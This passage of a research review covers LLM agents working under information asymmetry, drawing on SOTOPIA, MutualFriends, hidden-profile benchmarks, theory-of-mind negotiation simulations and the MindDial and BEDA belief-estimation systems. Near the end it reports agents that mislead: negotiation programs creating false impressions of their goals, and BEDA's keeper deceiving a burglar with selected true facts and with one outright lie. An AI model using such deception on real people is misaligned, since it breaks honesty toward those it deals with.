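| Goal score, all scenarios | 6.95 | 7.93 | 8.44 |
| Goal score, finding a friend | 5.86 | 6.00 | 9.78 |
| Goal score, haggling | 2.73 | 7.60 | 7.75 |
| Haggling dialogues with a deal | 30% | 93% | 94% |

Fine-tuning barely helped the agents find a friend. The agents had learned from the examples to suggest a name early, but not how to find the right one. In one dialogue, the fine-tuned Donovan asks about Chris, describes him when Benjamin doesn't recognise the name, and then moves on to Demetrius, whom Benjamin doesn't know either. Donovan could have narrowed the search by asking where Benjamin's friends worked, but a single author never needs to ask such questions, so the examples rarely include them.

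In haggling, fine-tuning raised the score almost to the single author's level. Zhou and colleagues think the agents probably just learned to agree, rather than to negotiate better. The scores support this. If dialogues average about 8.2 with a deal and 0.4 without one, whichever mode produced them, then the deal rates reproduce the private-goal and single-author scores exactly. On the same assumption, the fine-tuned agents' score would be 7.67, very close to the actual 7.60. The haggling score therefore reflected little more than how often the agents reached a deal.

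The fine-tuned agents also allow a comparison that Zhou and colleagues didn't set out to make. These agents still couldn't see their partner's goal, yet they scored nearly as well as an author who could see both goals. So the original agents' low score can't have been mainly due to missing information. They weren't willing to settle until they were fine-tuned.

The dialogues also became more natural after fine-tuning. Nine graduate students chose the more natural dialogue from each pair, giving 30 judgements per comparison. Before fine-tuning, they clearly preferred the single author's dialogues to those of the private-goal agents. Mutual access doesn't seem to have fixed this, as GPT-3.5 agents that had it still averaged 28 words per turn and sounded much like the private-goal agents. Fine-tuning brought the average down to 15 words, and the preference for the single author was no longer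 statistically significant (p = 0.07). With only 30 judgements, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate preference.

### Information or authorship?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that information asymmetry makes it harder for agents to reach their goals, and that single-author simulations greatly overestimate how well models would do under realistic conditions. The friend-finding results support both conclusions. Separate agents did as well as the single author once they were given the missing information, so who writes the dialogue hardly matters in that task.

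The choice of mode matters a great deal in haggling. The mutual-access and single-author modes provide the same information, so something else must cause the gap between their results. One obvious possible cause is that the single author controls both characters. The author can also plan the ending in advance, while an agent has to respond to whatever its partner does.

The instructions differed too. Separate agents could leave if they had reached their goals, felt uncomfortable, lost interest or patience, or had any other reason. The single author's instructions explained how to write that a character had left, but listed no reasons for leaving. Each separate agent was also told to try its best to reach its own goal, whereas the single author only had to write a script based on both characters' goals. These differences could easily account for some of the walkouts. An experimenter could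 check by giving every mode the same rule about leaving, or by having one model write both parts one turn at a time under the agents' instructions.

Another problem is that agents in the mutual-access mode still received the standard note saying that only they could see their own goal. Each agent could therefore see its partner's target price while believing that its own was secret. A seller who thinks their target is hidden may keep bluffing to a buyer who can see it, and the buyer may take the seller for dishonest or stubborn. So we can't infer from the haggling result what happens when both sides know that their goals are visible.

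Access to a partner's goals also can't make incompatible goals compatible. In the chair scenario, an agent that sees both target prices knows from the start that it can't satisfy both. It might look for a compromise or take the conflict as a good reason to leave.

GPT-4's ratings are also a weak measure of bargaining skill because they depended heavily on whether the agents reached a deal. A judge that mainly rewards agreement would miss the value lost in a poor deal, so a better test would measure what the deal was worth. *Mind or Message?* (2026) does this with 160 negotiations in which the value of every outcome is known in advance. The agents nearly always agreed, but they lost 20.5% of the available joint value. In 76.6% of their deals, they failed to choose the best option on an issue where both sides wanted the same thing.

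It is also risky to generalize about cooperation and competition from one task of each kind. Finding a mutual friend is an extreme case, because knowing the partner's private information almost solves the task. Two people planning a trip could know all of each other's wishes and still have a lot to work out. At the other extreme, a partner's goal may be so obvious that being told it adds almost nothing. In a scenario from Zhou and colleagues' original SOTOPIA paper, two friends are camping on a cold night with one blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. Each will probably know what the other wants after a message or two.

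Zhou and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They note that SOTOPIA has no scenarios about cooking or assembling furniture together, where sharing information would also be crucial, and that they tested only English. They warn that GPT-4's ratings may be biased towards certain styles of language and sometimes unreasonable, although earlier work found that they agreed well with people's on average. They accept that different prompts could change the results, but expect hidden information to remain a difficulty. They recommend that researchers use a standard "simulation card" to report what each simulated agent could see.

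### Later studies with newer models

In *Resonant Minds*, Shangguan, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the experiment. They ran GPT-4o on the same 90 scenarios with 50 new characters, and compared private-goal dialogues with dialogues written with full knowledge of both sides. A judge model scored the full-information dialogues 8.87 for goal completion and the private-goal ones 6.54, a larger gap than GPT-3.5 had shown in 2024.

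People saw almost no such gap. When 22 raters scored a sample of the dialogues from 1 to 5 for goal achievement, the full-information ones averaged 3.82 and the private-goal ones 3.76. The sample covered only bargaining, choosing a film and a dispute in a dormitory, so the human and model ratings aren't strictly comparable. Still, the small gap is a reason to doubt that the judge model was measuring only goal completion. The raters did prefer the full-information dialogues overall. Given a choice that also included dialogues from a third system, 40.5% preferred the full-information version and 23.5% the private-goal one. Perhaps the judge model's scores also reflected how well the dialogues read.

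Shangguan and colleagues also found leaks like those in the 2024 study. In one full-information dialogue, an employee named Kai mentions only "a personal situation", and his partner Chen replies that family comes first, though Kai has said nothing about his family.

Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, tested one-sided access, which the 2024 study had left out. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played against GPT-4o on the same 90 scenarios. Its goal score was 6.71 with no access and 7.62 when the researchers told it its partner's true intention at every turn. When it instead received a list of the partner's possible intentions with a probability for each, revised after every message, its score rose to 7.32, about two thirds of the gain from full access. However, GPT-4o produced those probabilities, so some of the improvement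 may have come from the stronger model's interpretation of the conversation.

On the 14 scenarios in SOTOPIA's hard subset, Qwen scored 5.90 with no access to its partner's intention, 5.93 with the estimated intentions and 6.14 with the true intention. Access may help less in difficult situations, where knowing what the partner wants doesn't resolve the conflict, but 14 dialogues are too few to establish this.

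Better models may have less need for access to a partner's goals, but only a comparison within one study can show whether the effect of access has shrunk. Xia and colleagues also report private-goal scores of 8.19 for GPT-4o and 8.42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about the same as GPT-3.5 achieved in 2024 when it wrote both parts. This is only suggestive, because the judge and the partner had both changed. Even the same model can score very differently in different studies. With private goals on the same 90 scenarios, GPT-4o scored 8.19 in Xia and colleagues' study and 6.54 in that of Shangguan and colleagues. The difference of 1.65 points is larger than the gap between private-goal and single-author dialogues for GPT-3.5.

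In *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), agents received no private information, but predicted how their partner would react before finalising each move. This improved scores on the hard subset for most of the model combinations tested, by up to 18%, though the effects differed between cooperative and competitive scenarios. None of the three follow-ups included a pair of agents who could both see each other's goals, so they don't retest the 2024 finding about mutual access.

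*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) runs the hard subset with nearly the same prompt as the 2024 study, still including permission to leave out of boredom or impatience. Low scores on these scenarios may therefore still partly reflect how readily a model leaves the conversation.

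## Cooperative tasks: finding what the partner knows

When two agents are searching for a mutual friend, one that can see its partner's list of friends has almost solved the task. Agents without access have to get the same information by talking, which requires good questions and useful answers. They also need to realise that the partner knows something they don't, and in many tasks they get no indication of this.

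### Searching two lists

In He et al.'s MutualFriends task, both players have to select the shared friend to win. Each friend has three or four attributes, such as a hobby or a preference for mornings or evenings. To discourage guessing, the website let each player select a friend only once every ten seconds.

Naming friends one at a time takes (*n* + 1)/2 names on average for a list of *n*, which is three for a list of five and 6.5 for a list of twelve. Asking about attributes can be much faster. If three of the player's friends work for Google and the partner knows nobody there, one question rules out all three. In the ideal case, where each answer rules out half of the remaining friends, three or four questions are enough for a list of twelve.

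When a player asks whether the partner has a friend at Google, "yes" is usually less informative than "no", since the partner's friend there may be someone else. Players can give more information by saying how many friends they have in each category. In one game with nine friends on each list, a player mentioned having four friends at TRT Holdings. The other player replied that Kathleen was their only friend there, and both selected her. Naming friends one at a time would have taken five names on average to find the match.

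People found such shortcuts without instruction. They tended to start with attributes that have few possible values, such as time of day. Games took 91 seconds on average.

He and colleagues also built programs to play the game. The best, DynoNet, was a neural network that kept a graph of the friends and attributes mentioned so far. It succeeded in 96% of games with a copy of itself, compared with 90% for a hand-written program and 82% for pairs of people. DynoNet's lead came partly from guessing. Two copies of it made about four selections per game, while pairs of people made about two, the minimum needed to win. When the programs played with people, DynoNet succeeded in 87% of games, about the same as the hand-written program (88%) and human pairs (89%).

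### Do extra turns help?

Much newer models still guess a lot. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a harder version of the game, with 9, 16 or 25 people on each list and five details that all had to match. The researchers gave each player 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), divided over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. An ideal pair never does worse with more turns, because the players can split any two-message conversation into shorter messages, and it does better whenever one player's answer helps the other decide what to say next.

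Success in the friend search rose with the number of turns, mainly because the models usually proposed one person per turn and so got more guesses. With 16 turns, a simple program that proposed people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode on.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had pairs work out which of two chess positions came earlier in a game, answer questions about two photographs when each player saw only one, and pick out an image from a partner's description. Extra turns mostly didn't help in these tasks, and in the image-picking tasks every model got worse. The main reason was that the models stopped too early. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged fewer than four of the 16 turns allowed in one of these tasks, although its instructions encouraged it to ask when unsure.

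Too much agreement doesn't seem to have been the cause. In the chess task, when one Gemini 2.5 Pro player suggested an answer before the end and its partner accepted it, the answer was right 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the model's games overall.

People doing a similar image task succeeded 86–91% of the time and used only about 60 words per image combined. The comparison with the models is rough because people had more images to choose from, but could talk as much as they liked and always had a matching image to find. Newer Gemini Flash models showed much the same trends as the older ones.

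### Asking for the missing piece

Asking a question is worth a turn when the partner can't tell which of its facts matter. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested this with one agent that knew an error code and another that had a manual with a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 codes. With 64 codes, an agent that has the manual but doesn't know the code needs 64 bits to send every decision in a single message. If the other agent names the code first, the question takes 6 bits and the answer takes one.

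With 64 tokens for messages, two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 cases correctly when they asked first, but only 74 when the agent holding the manual sent as many entries as would fit. Asking made no difference when both agents knew the code from the start, or when the researchers compressed the whole manual to fit the limit.

Sending everything can also make the receiving model less accurate. When given all 1,024 codes in a compact manual, the larger Qwen model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, compared with all 25 when it asked for the one code it needed. It also answered all 25 correctly from the full manual when it could reason for longer. But not every model asks reliably. Google's small Gemma model left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and did no better when it could ask than when it couldn't.

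An agent is more likely to ask a useful question if it keeps track of what it doesn't know. *Autonomous Agents for Collaborative Task under Information Asymmetry* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes iAgents, a system in which each agent represents one person and sees only that person's information. Each agent writes a plan listing the facts it needs, checks the list before each message, and fills in the answers as they arrive.

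On their benchmark, InformativeBench, GPT-3.5 agents scored between 12% and 37% on three kinds of scheduling problem with this plan, and never above 10% without it. The plan barely helped with questions about the television series *Friends*, where agents had to search the records of 140 characters and the harder part was retrieving the right facts. Even GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored only 23% on the hardest task, finding a time when six people were all free.

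### When nobody suspects that anything is hidden

Players in the friend search know that their lists differ. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a task, now called a hidden profile, in which people are not told that their information differs. A group has to choose between several options. All members receive some shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and each member also receives facts that nobody else has. The group can identify the best option only by combining these private facts.

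*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives the example of four agents choosing where to evacuate a town. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together these four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so North Hill is the right choice. None of the four looks decisive alone, so each agent has little reason to mention the one it knows.

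Shared facts are also more likely to come up by chance. If each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a private fact 30% of the time. The chance that all four private facts come up is less than 1%. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 review of hidden-profile experiments, which found that human groups discussed much more shared than private information. They were also less likely to choose correctly than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

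Li and colleagues turned the design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. Using 15 models, they compared groups in which each agent had part of the information with single agents that had all of it. They also gave the three tasks they wrote to groups of people.

| Percentage correct | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
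| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1, same 3 tasks | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8–22 (range) | 30.1 (average) | 80.7 (average) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 |

Discussion closed 54% of the performance gap between partial and full information for people, but only 31% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 15 models, while the small GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that did well when given all the facts didn't reliably do well in a group.

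Part of this contrast is by design. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own. But they didn't select tasks by how well groups did after discussion, so the low scores there are a real finding.

GPT-4.1 groups of three improved by 35 percentage points through discussion, and groups of seven by less than one point. Larger groups have more private facts to collect, so it is plausible that they gain less. But the evidence that the gain shrinks steadily with group size is weak, because groups of six improved more than groups of five (20 points against 6), and each group size above four was tested on only five tasks.

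### Why the facts stay hidden

Li and colleagues made every agent reveal all its information in its first message, to test whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to combine them. On a sample of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 93% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 98%. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so giving them access to the information solved nearly all of the problem, as it did in the friend search.

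Warning the agents that they had different information helped much less. On the three hand-written tasks, the warning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 23% to 37%, and telling the agents to share everything they knew raised it to 47%. So the agents failed only partly because they didn't suspect that their information differed.

A fixed procedure worked better, even though it didn't mention that the agents' information differed. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and any remaining doubts before voting. On the 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4% to 80% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4% to 74% for the smaller Flash-Lite. However, the two Gemini models had scored 55% and 39% with ordinary discussion on the full benchmark of 65 tasks. Unless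 the sample was unusually hard, something else about the comparison must have lowered the starting scores. The procedure would probably help less on the full benchmark.

Asking for facts matters because agents' opinions can leave out the information the group needs. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Each estimates a 50% chance of a match, whichever connector it knows about, so they learn nothing by exchanging estimates, but they can find out whether the connectors match by exchanging their names. In a fuller version with several product details, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the details gave it in all 60.

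Agents may also hide their disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled a group in which most members start out wrong. Let *c* be the probability that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and *a* the probability that it then comes to hold that answer in private too. Let γ be the net rate at which agents who state their own view and meet disagreement move from wrong answers to right ones. A small correct minority grows only if

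(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < γ/(γ + *a*).

The minority can win only if open disagreement corrects more agents than conformity converts. If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, for example, this can happen only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on hidden-profile tasks by asking each agent for its answer both in public and in private. The further a group was above its limit, the less it gained from discussion. Models that reason before answering hid disagreement less often, but they more readily adopted the majority's answer in private, which lowered the limit. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. Switching reasoning off made discussion more useful. These results may not fully carry over to free conversation, because the agents could post only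 a recommendation and at most one private clue per round.

A controller outside the group can also manage the discussion. Babu and colleagues built one that monitors how confident, divided and repetitive the agents are, then chooses who should speak and whether to request new evidence or challenge the leading answer. Across 12 models, this improved accuracy over fixed speaking orders, and the groups were sometimes more accurate than agents that had seen all the evidence from the start. The controller needs a lot of extra computation because it may simulate every possible next step before choosing one.

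### Succeeding without sharing

A group can choose correctly without having pooled its knowledge. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided reliable facts about medical cases and disasters among agents, then checked the group's answer and how well the group could reconstruct all the facts. In two settings, dividing the facts reduced reconstruction quality by 34%, but reduced correct answers by only 7% and 12%. The questions often didn't depend on the missing facts, though a later question might.

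Agents can also replace communication with trial and error. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts Einstein puzzles, a type of logic problem, into a game for two agents on opposite sides of a table. They must sort objects into four bins, each within reach of only one agent. Rules such as "these two objects go in the same bin" determine where each object belongs, but each agent has only some of the rules. On each turn an agent can move an object or, if the experiment allows it, share a rule or ask for one.

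The researchers trained small open models on example games under four conditions: agents could provide information, seek it, do both, or do neither. They also tested a program that rejected impossible moves and moves that conflicted with what the agent could deduce. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which played both sides.

| What agents could do | Games solved | Games solved with the checking program |
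| --- | --- | --- |
| Provide and seek | 59% | 89% |
| Seek only | 57% | 83% |
| Provide only | 37% | 65% |
| Neither | 38% | 54% |
| Neither, without written reasoning | 85% | 94% |

Seeking worked better than providing because an agent can ask for what it needs, whereas an agent that volunteers information has to guess what its partner needs. When agents could only provide information, 79% of the rules they shared were redundant. Pairs in which one agent could only provide and the other could only seek did especially badly, solving 41% of games even with the checking program. The seeker could reveal its rules only when asked, and the provider couldn't ask.

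The silent agents in the last row did best. Peng and colleagues found that they had memorised common sequences of moves and kept trying to place objects until a placement succeeded. With only four bins, an agent needs few guesses to find the right one, and a rejected placement gives it some of the information its partner could have shared. Silent agents also spend no turns on useless messages. But they didn't understand the rules any better, and a similar Qwen model without written reasoning solved only 35% of games in silence.

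In a further experiment, 30 people each played 12 games with the trained agents. They succeeded in 92.2% of games with agents that could both provide and seek information, and in 91.1% with silent agents. Games took about 19 steps with either kind of agent. But games with silent agents had almost twice as many rejected placements (3.6 against 1.9), and people found these agents the most confusing. People still sent them about three messages per game, as many as they sent to agents that could answer.

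### When sharing everything is not enough

Many cooperative tasks, unlike the friend search, remain difficult even after everyone has all the information. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, built 180 such tasks about designing menus and dividing up work. In the menu tasks, two agents with different information about ingredients and guests' tastes must agree on what to serve. In the work tasks, a leader and two workers each know their own resources and some of the shared ones, and the leader decides who does what.

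The researchers compared agents discussing with only their own information, one agent working alone with all the information, and agents discussing when they all had all of it. For the work tasks, the average scores as a percentage of the best possible result were:

| Model | Discussion, own information | One agent, all information | Discussion, all information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 80 | 92 | 96 |
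| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 59 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50 | 41 | 55 |

Giving every agent all the information raised DeepSeek's score in discussion by 34 points but GPT-4.1-mini's by only 5. The smaller model still couldn't plan the work well. Discussion also helped when every agent already had all the information, adding 21 points for GLM-4.7 compared with one agent working alone, apparently because it let agents correct mistakes. Comparing a group with divided information to one fully informed agent therefore mixes the harm from dividing the information with the benefit of checking the work. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' internal reasoning, which may have left more mistakes to correct in discussion.

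The form of the information also affected the scores. When the menu agents had exact numbers, GPT-5.1 scored 96 in discussion and 97 as a single agent with all the information, so dividing the information barely lowered its score. When they had partial descriptions of the guests' tastes in ordinary language, it scored 56 in discussion and 91 as a single agent. Four in ten of the menus it agreed on in discussion were impossible to make or broke another requirement.

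Agents may not use a good plan even when they have one. In the work tasks, the researchers also gave agents a program that computed the best plan from the agents' beliefs about everyone's resources. With GPT-5.1, the program's last plan averaged 97% of the best possible result, but the agents never adopted it exactly, and their own plans averaged 76%.

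## Inferring the partner's beliefs and goals from the conversation

An agent without access to its partner's goals and beliefs can only estimate them, and a wrong estimate can be worse than none. Simulations with simple programs show most clearly when estimating helps, because the experimenter knows exactly how each program reasons.

### Orders of theory of mind

Researchers classify theory of mind by how many levels deep an agent reasons about other minds. A zero-order agent predicts what its partner will do only from the partner's past behaviour. A first-order agent also considers what the partner believes and wants. A second-order agent also considers that the partner may be reasoning about what the agent believes and wants.

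Suppose Ann has mostly played rock in a long game of rock, paper, scissors. A zero-order opponent expects more rock and plays paper. If Ann uses first-order reasoning, she expects paper and plays scissors. A second-order opponent expects scissors and plays rock.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, measured how much each extra order helps by having programs play this game and three other zero-sum games. Each program faced an opponent one order below it, and relied most on whichever order had been predicting that opponent well. First-order programs usually beat zero-order ones, and second-order programs usually beat first-order ones. Third-order programs had only a small advantage over second-order ones, and a fourth order added almost nothing.

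The returns fell off because the weaker, second-order program kept changing how it played, which left the third-order program no stable pattern to learn. The second-order program's predictions eventually all fail, so it loses confidence in them and goes back to zero-order play. The third-order program then adapts to exploit this, which makes it predictable again, and its opponent returns to second-order play. The result was much the same when the game had five moves instead of three.

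Theory of mind also wasn't always the best use of a program's resources. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a program seemed to gain more from remembering its opponent's past moves than from reasoning about the opponent's beliefs. In a more complex game, where players bid with five tokens, each usable only once, theory of mind helped in ways that memory didn't.

The evidence is more mixed for cooperation. In *Negotiating with other minds*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) cite their earlier simulations of a communication game, in which higher-order reasoning helped partners cooperate sooner. They also cite models in which cooperation emerges without any theory of mind, and describe work by Devaine and colleagues on evolving populations of agents. In hide-and-seek, only agents with the highest order of reasoning survived. In a coordination game, the population settled at two thirds second-order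 agents and one third first-order agents, so higher-order reasoning wasn't always better.

### Working out a goal from offers

Negotiation combines shared and competing interests. In the 2015 study, pairs of programs played Colored Trails, a game on a board of 25 coloured tiles. Each player starts in the centre with four coloured chips and a secret goal tile, and must hand in a chip of the matching colour to step onto a tile. Players earn 100 points for each step towards their goal, 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. They take turns proposing trades until one accepts or leaves, and both lose a point for every offer. A trade can help both players if they need different colours, but they also compete for spare chips.

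An agent with theory of mind treats each offer as evidence about the partner's goal. It rules out any goal for which the trade wouldn't benefit the partner, then gives more weight to goals for which the offer is close to the best one the partner could have made. In one example, the partner offers a grey chip for a black one. The trade would earn the partner 600 points if its goal is in the bottom right corner, but only 50 if its goal is in the bottom left. With the bottom left goal, the partner could have earned 150 by offering a white chip instead, so the agent considers that goal unlikely.

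Understanding the partner's goal didn't guarantee a good share of the gains. Two zero-order agents could do very well together, but each could get more by adjusting its offers more slowly. If neither adjusted at all, the negotiation failed. A first-order agent prevented this failure by making offers its partner would accept, but a stubborn zero-order partner took most of the gains without understanding anything about the other's goal.

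Second-order agents nearly always earned more than first-order partners. They could take into account what their own offers revealed, and either signal their goal or create a false impression of it. Sometimes they made an offer they expected the partner to reject, to get a better counteroffer. When two second-order agents met, they shared the gains fairly evenly, and each agent's best behaviour was also best for the pair. But their highest joint value was below the best that zero-order pairs could achieve, partly because they took longer to agree. Against a zero-order partner, second-order reasoning was no better than first-order reasoning.

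de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found a similar pattern in another study of trading. First-order agents made better trades, second-order agents improved on them by considering rival offers, and further orders seemed to add less.

An agent could benefit from a partner model that wasn't fully accurate. The programs in the 2015 study assumed that their partner adjusted its offers as quickly as they did. This was usually wrong, but second-order agents still did well. First-order agents could do badly because of the same assumption. When a slow-adjusting first-order agent had to go first against a zero-order partner, it made no offer, because it expected the partner to adjust as slowly as it did.

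People seem to adapt their reasoning to their partner. de Weerd and colleagues had 27 students play 24 negotiations each, eight against each of three types of program: zero-order, first-order and second-order. The students scored 60 points more than the zero-order programs, 50 points less than the first-order ones, and about the same as the second-order ones. Their offers most resembled second-order reasoning when the program also used it, although nobody had told them that the programs differed in this way.

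### Adding belief estimates to language models

Language models don't come with a separate partner model that can be inspected, but researchers can add one. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Common Ground Alignment and Negotiation through Theory of Mind Modeling*, did this with a system called MindDial. Before each message, one language model generates the speaker's best guess at the answer and the speaker's estimate of the partner's guess. A second model then writes a message to resolve any difference between the two guesses. For example, if Alice believes the mutual friend is Joe Smith and thinks Bob means Joe Davis, she can reply "No, Smith".

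In the MutualFriends game, these estimates raised the success rate of GPT-3.5 from 11% to 24%, but that of GPT-4 only from 75% to 76%. Llama 2 models were right about the players' beliefs only about a third of the time, and such poor estimates could make agents succeed less often than they did with no estimates.

Qiu and colleagues also tested MindDial on CaSiNo, a negotiation game based on a collection of dialogues between people. Two neighbours at a campsite divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each has a private ranking of the three goods, and gets 5 points for every package of their favourite, 4 for their second choice and 3 for their last. If they don't agree, each gets 5 points in total.

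When both campers have the same ranking, every complete division gives them a combined 36 points. When their rankings differ, they can reach 39 or 42 by giving each package to whoever values it more. This makes the partner's ranking worth knowing, especially if it differs from the agent's own.

With belief estimates, GPT-4's share of Pareto-efficient outcomes rose from 8% to 20%, and the average total rose from 33.7 points to 35.0, but many points still went unclaimed. Qiu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often gave each camper one package of a good and left the third unallocated, a mistake an agent can avoid without understanding its partner.

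### How BEDA decides what to say

MindDial puts its estimates into the prompt and leaves the language model to decide how to use them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, added a rule that selects which facts the model should use. Their system has four parts:

1. **A set of possible facts.** The researchers list these in advance. In CaSiNo, for example, they are statements about each camper's ranking.
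2. **Two belief estimators.** One estimates the probability that each fact is true, and the other the probability that the partner knows it. Where the system needs to learn these estimates, it uses small classifiers based on BERT, an older language model, and trains them on dialogues labelled with the players' beliefs.
3. **A selection rule.** This keeps only the facts that suit the kind of message the agent wants to send.
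4. **A generator.** An ordinary language model writes the message from the task, the conversation so far and the selected facts.

The selection rule depends on whether the agent wants to build on shared knowledge or exploit a gap in the partner's knowledge. Let *E* be a fact, and let *K*<sub>B</sub>*E* mean that the partner B knows it. *P*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the speaker A assigns to something, and ε is the small chance of error that A tolerates. For a cooperative message, which Li and colleagues call an alignment act, the conditions are:

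*P*<sub>A</sub>(*E*) ≥ 1 − ε and *P*<sub>A</sub>(*K*<sub>B</sub>*E*) ≥ 1 − ε.

The speaker must be nearly certain both that the fact is true and that the partner knows it. For an adversarial message, the conditions are:

*P*<sub>A</sub>(*E*) ≥ 1 − ε and *P*<sub>A</sub>(¬*K*<sub>B</sub>*E*) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here the speaker must be nearly certain that the fact is true and that the partner does not know it. If several facts qualify, they are all equally suitable under the rule.

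Adversarial messages can therefore mislead with true facts. Li and colleagues tested this in a game where a homeowner, the keeper, tries to get a burglar to open the wrong one of two containers. In one dialogue, a Rolex watch is in a resin container and a pen cap is in a plastic box. The keeper truthfully mentions a noise from the resin container to make it seem suspicious, and the burglar chooses the box. But the rule controls only which facts the generator receives, so the generator can still lie. The same keeper says that nobody has touched the box, although the burglar's friend opened it three hours earlier.

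In MutualFriends, the estimator predicts which attributes the partner currently thinks the mutual friend has. The prompt then instructs the generator to check its own list for a match and to give all of a friend's attributes when describing one, which brings new information into the conversation. Players need this information because they would never find the friend if they followed the alignment rule literally and only repeated shared knowledge.

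### What correct and incorrect beliefs did

BEDA raised the keeper's success rate with all seven models tested, by 5 to 21 percentage points. The largest gain was for GPT-4.1-nano, from 52.7% to 73.3%. When Li and colleagues gave the system random beliefs as a control, the keeper's success rate changed by only about 2 points on average, so most of BEDA's gain came from better beliefs and not just from more text about beliefs in the prompt.

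In MutualFriends, wrong beliefs could do much more harm:

| Success rate in MutualFriends | No added beliefs | Random beliefs | BEDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 33.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 33.3% | 15.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 55.7% | 41.1% | 64.1% |

Random beliefs cut GPT-4o-mini's success rate by more than half, while BEDA's estimates raised it by less than 2 points. Much of the drop probably comes from the prompt's instruction that a friend can be the mutual friend only if they match what the partner supposedly believes. An agent that follows this instruction with a false belief will reject the right person. GPT-4 did no worse with random beliefs, perhaps because it detected that they didn't fit the conversation.

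Li and colleagues report an average gain of 9.3 points from BEDA in MutualFriends, but this depends heavily on GPT-3.5, which gained 30. The other four models gained 4 points on average, and the smaller Qwen model did slightly worse with BEDA. The GPT-3.5 gain is also doubtful because Li and colleagues probably reused old results as the baseline. The success rate and number of turns they report for GPT-3.5 without beliefs match those that Qiu and colleagues had already published for an earlier version of the model. When Li and colleagues asked their own version to reason step by step without added beliefs, it succeeded 32.6% of the time, and BEDA improved on that by 8.5 points.

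Belief estimates could also make conversations more efficient. GPT-4 agents took 7.9 turns on average with BEDA, compared with 9.7 without it. Without the estimates, they sometimes repeated themselves. In one dialogue, they kept suggesting the same two people, a microbiology graduate and an education graduate, after both players had ruled them out.

With GPT-4, BEDA succeeded in 82.5% of games and MindDial in 76.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that estimating beliefs isn't enough without a good way to use them. That is plausible, but this comparison doesn't establish it because the systems' belief estimates also differed. BEDA's trained classifier was 90% accurate on a test where guessing would score 50%, while GPT-4's estimates in MindDial were about 77% accurate on a different test. Giving both systems the same estimates would show how much the selection rule contributes.

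Estimating beliefs was harder in CaSiNo, where the campers' interests partly conflict. BEDA's estimator correctly judged which of two goods a camper ranked higher 74% of the time, again compared with 50% for guessing. With GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smallest Llama 2 model, BEDA agents got the highest average reward from completed deals. But this average excludes failed negotiations, and BEDA's deal rate was competitive but not clearly the best, so it's unclear how much the agents gained overall.

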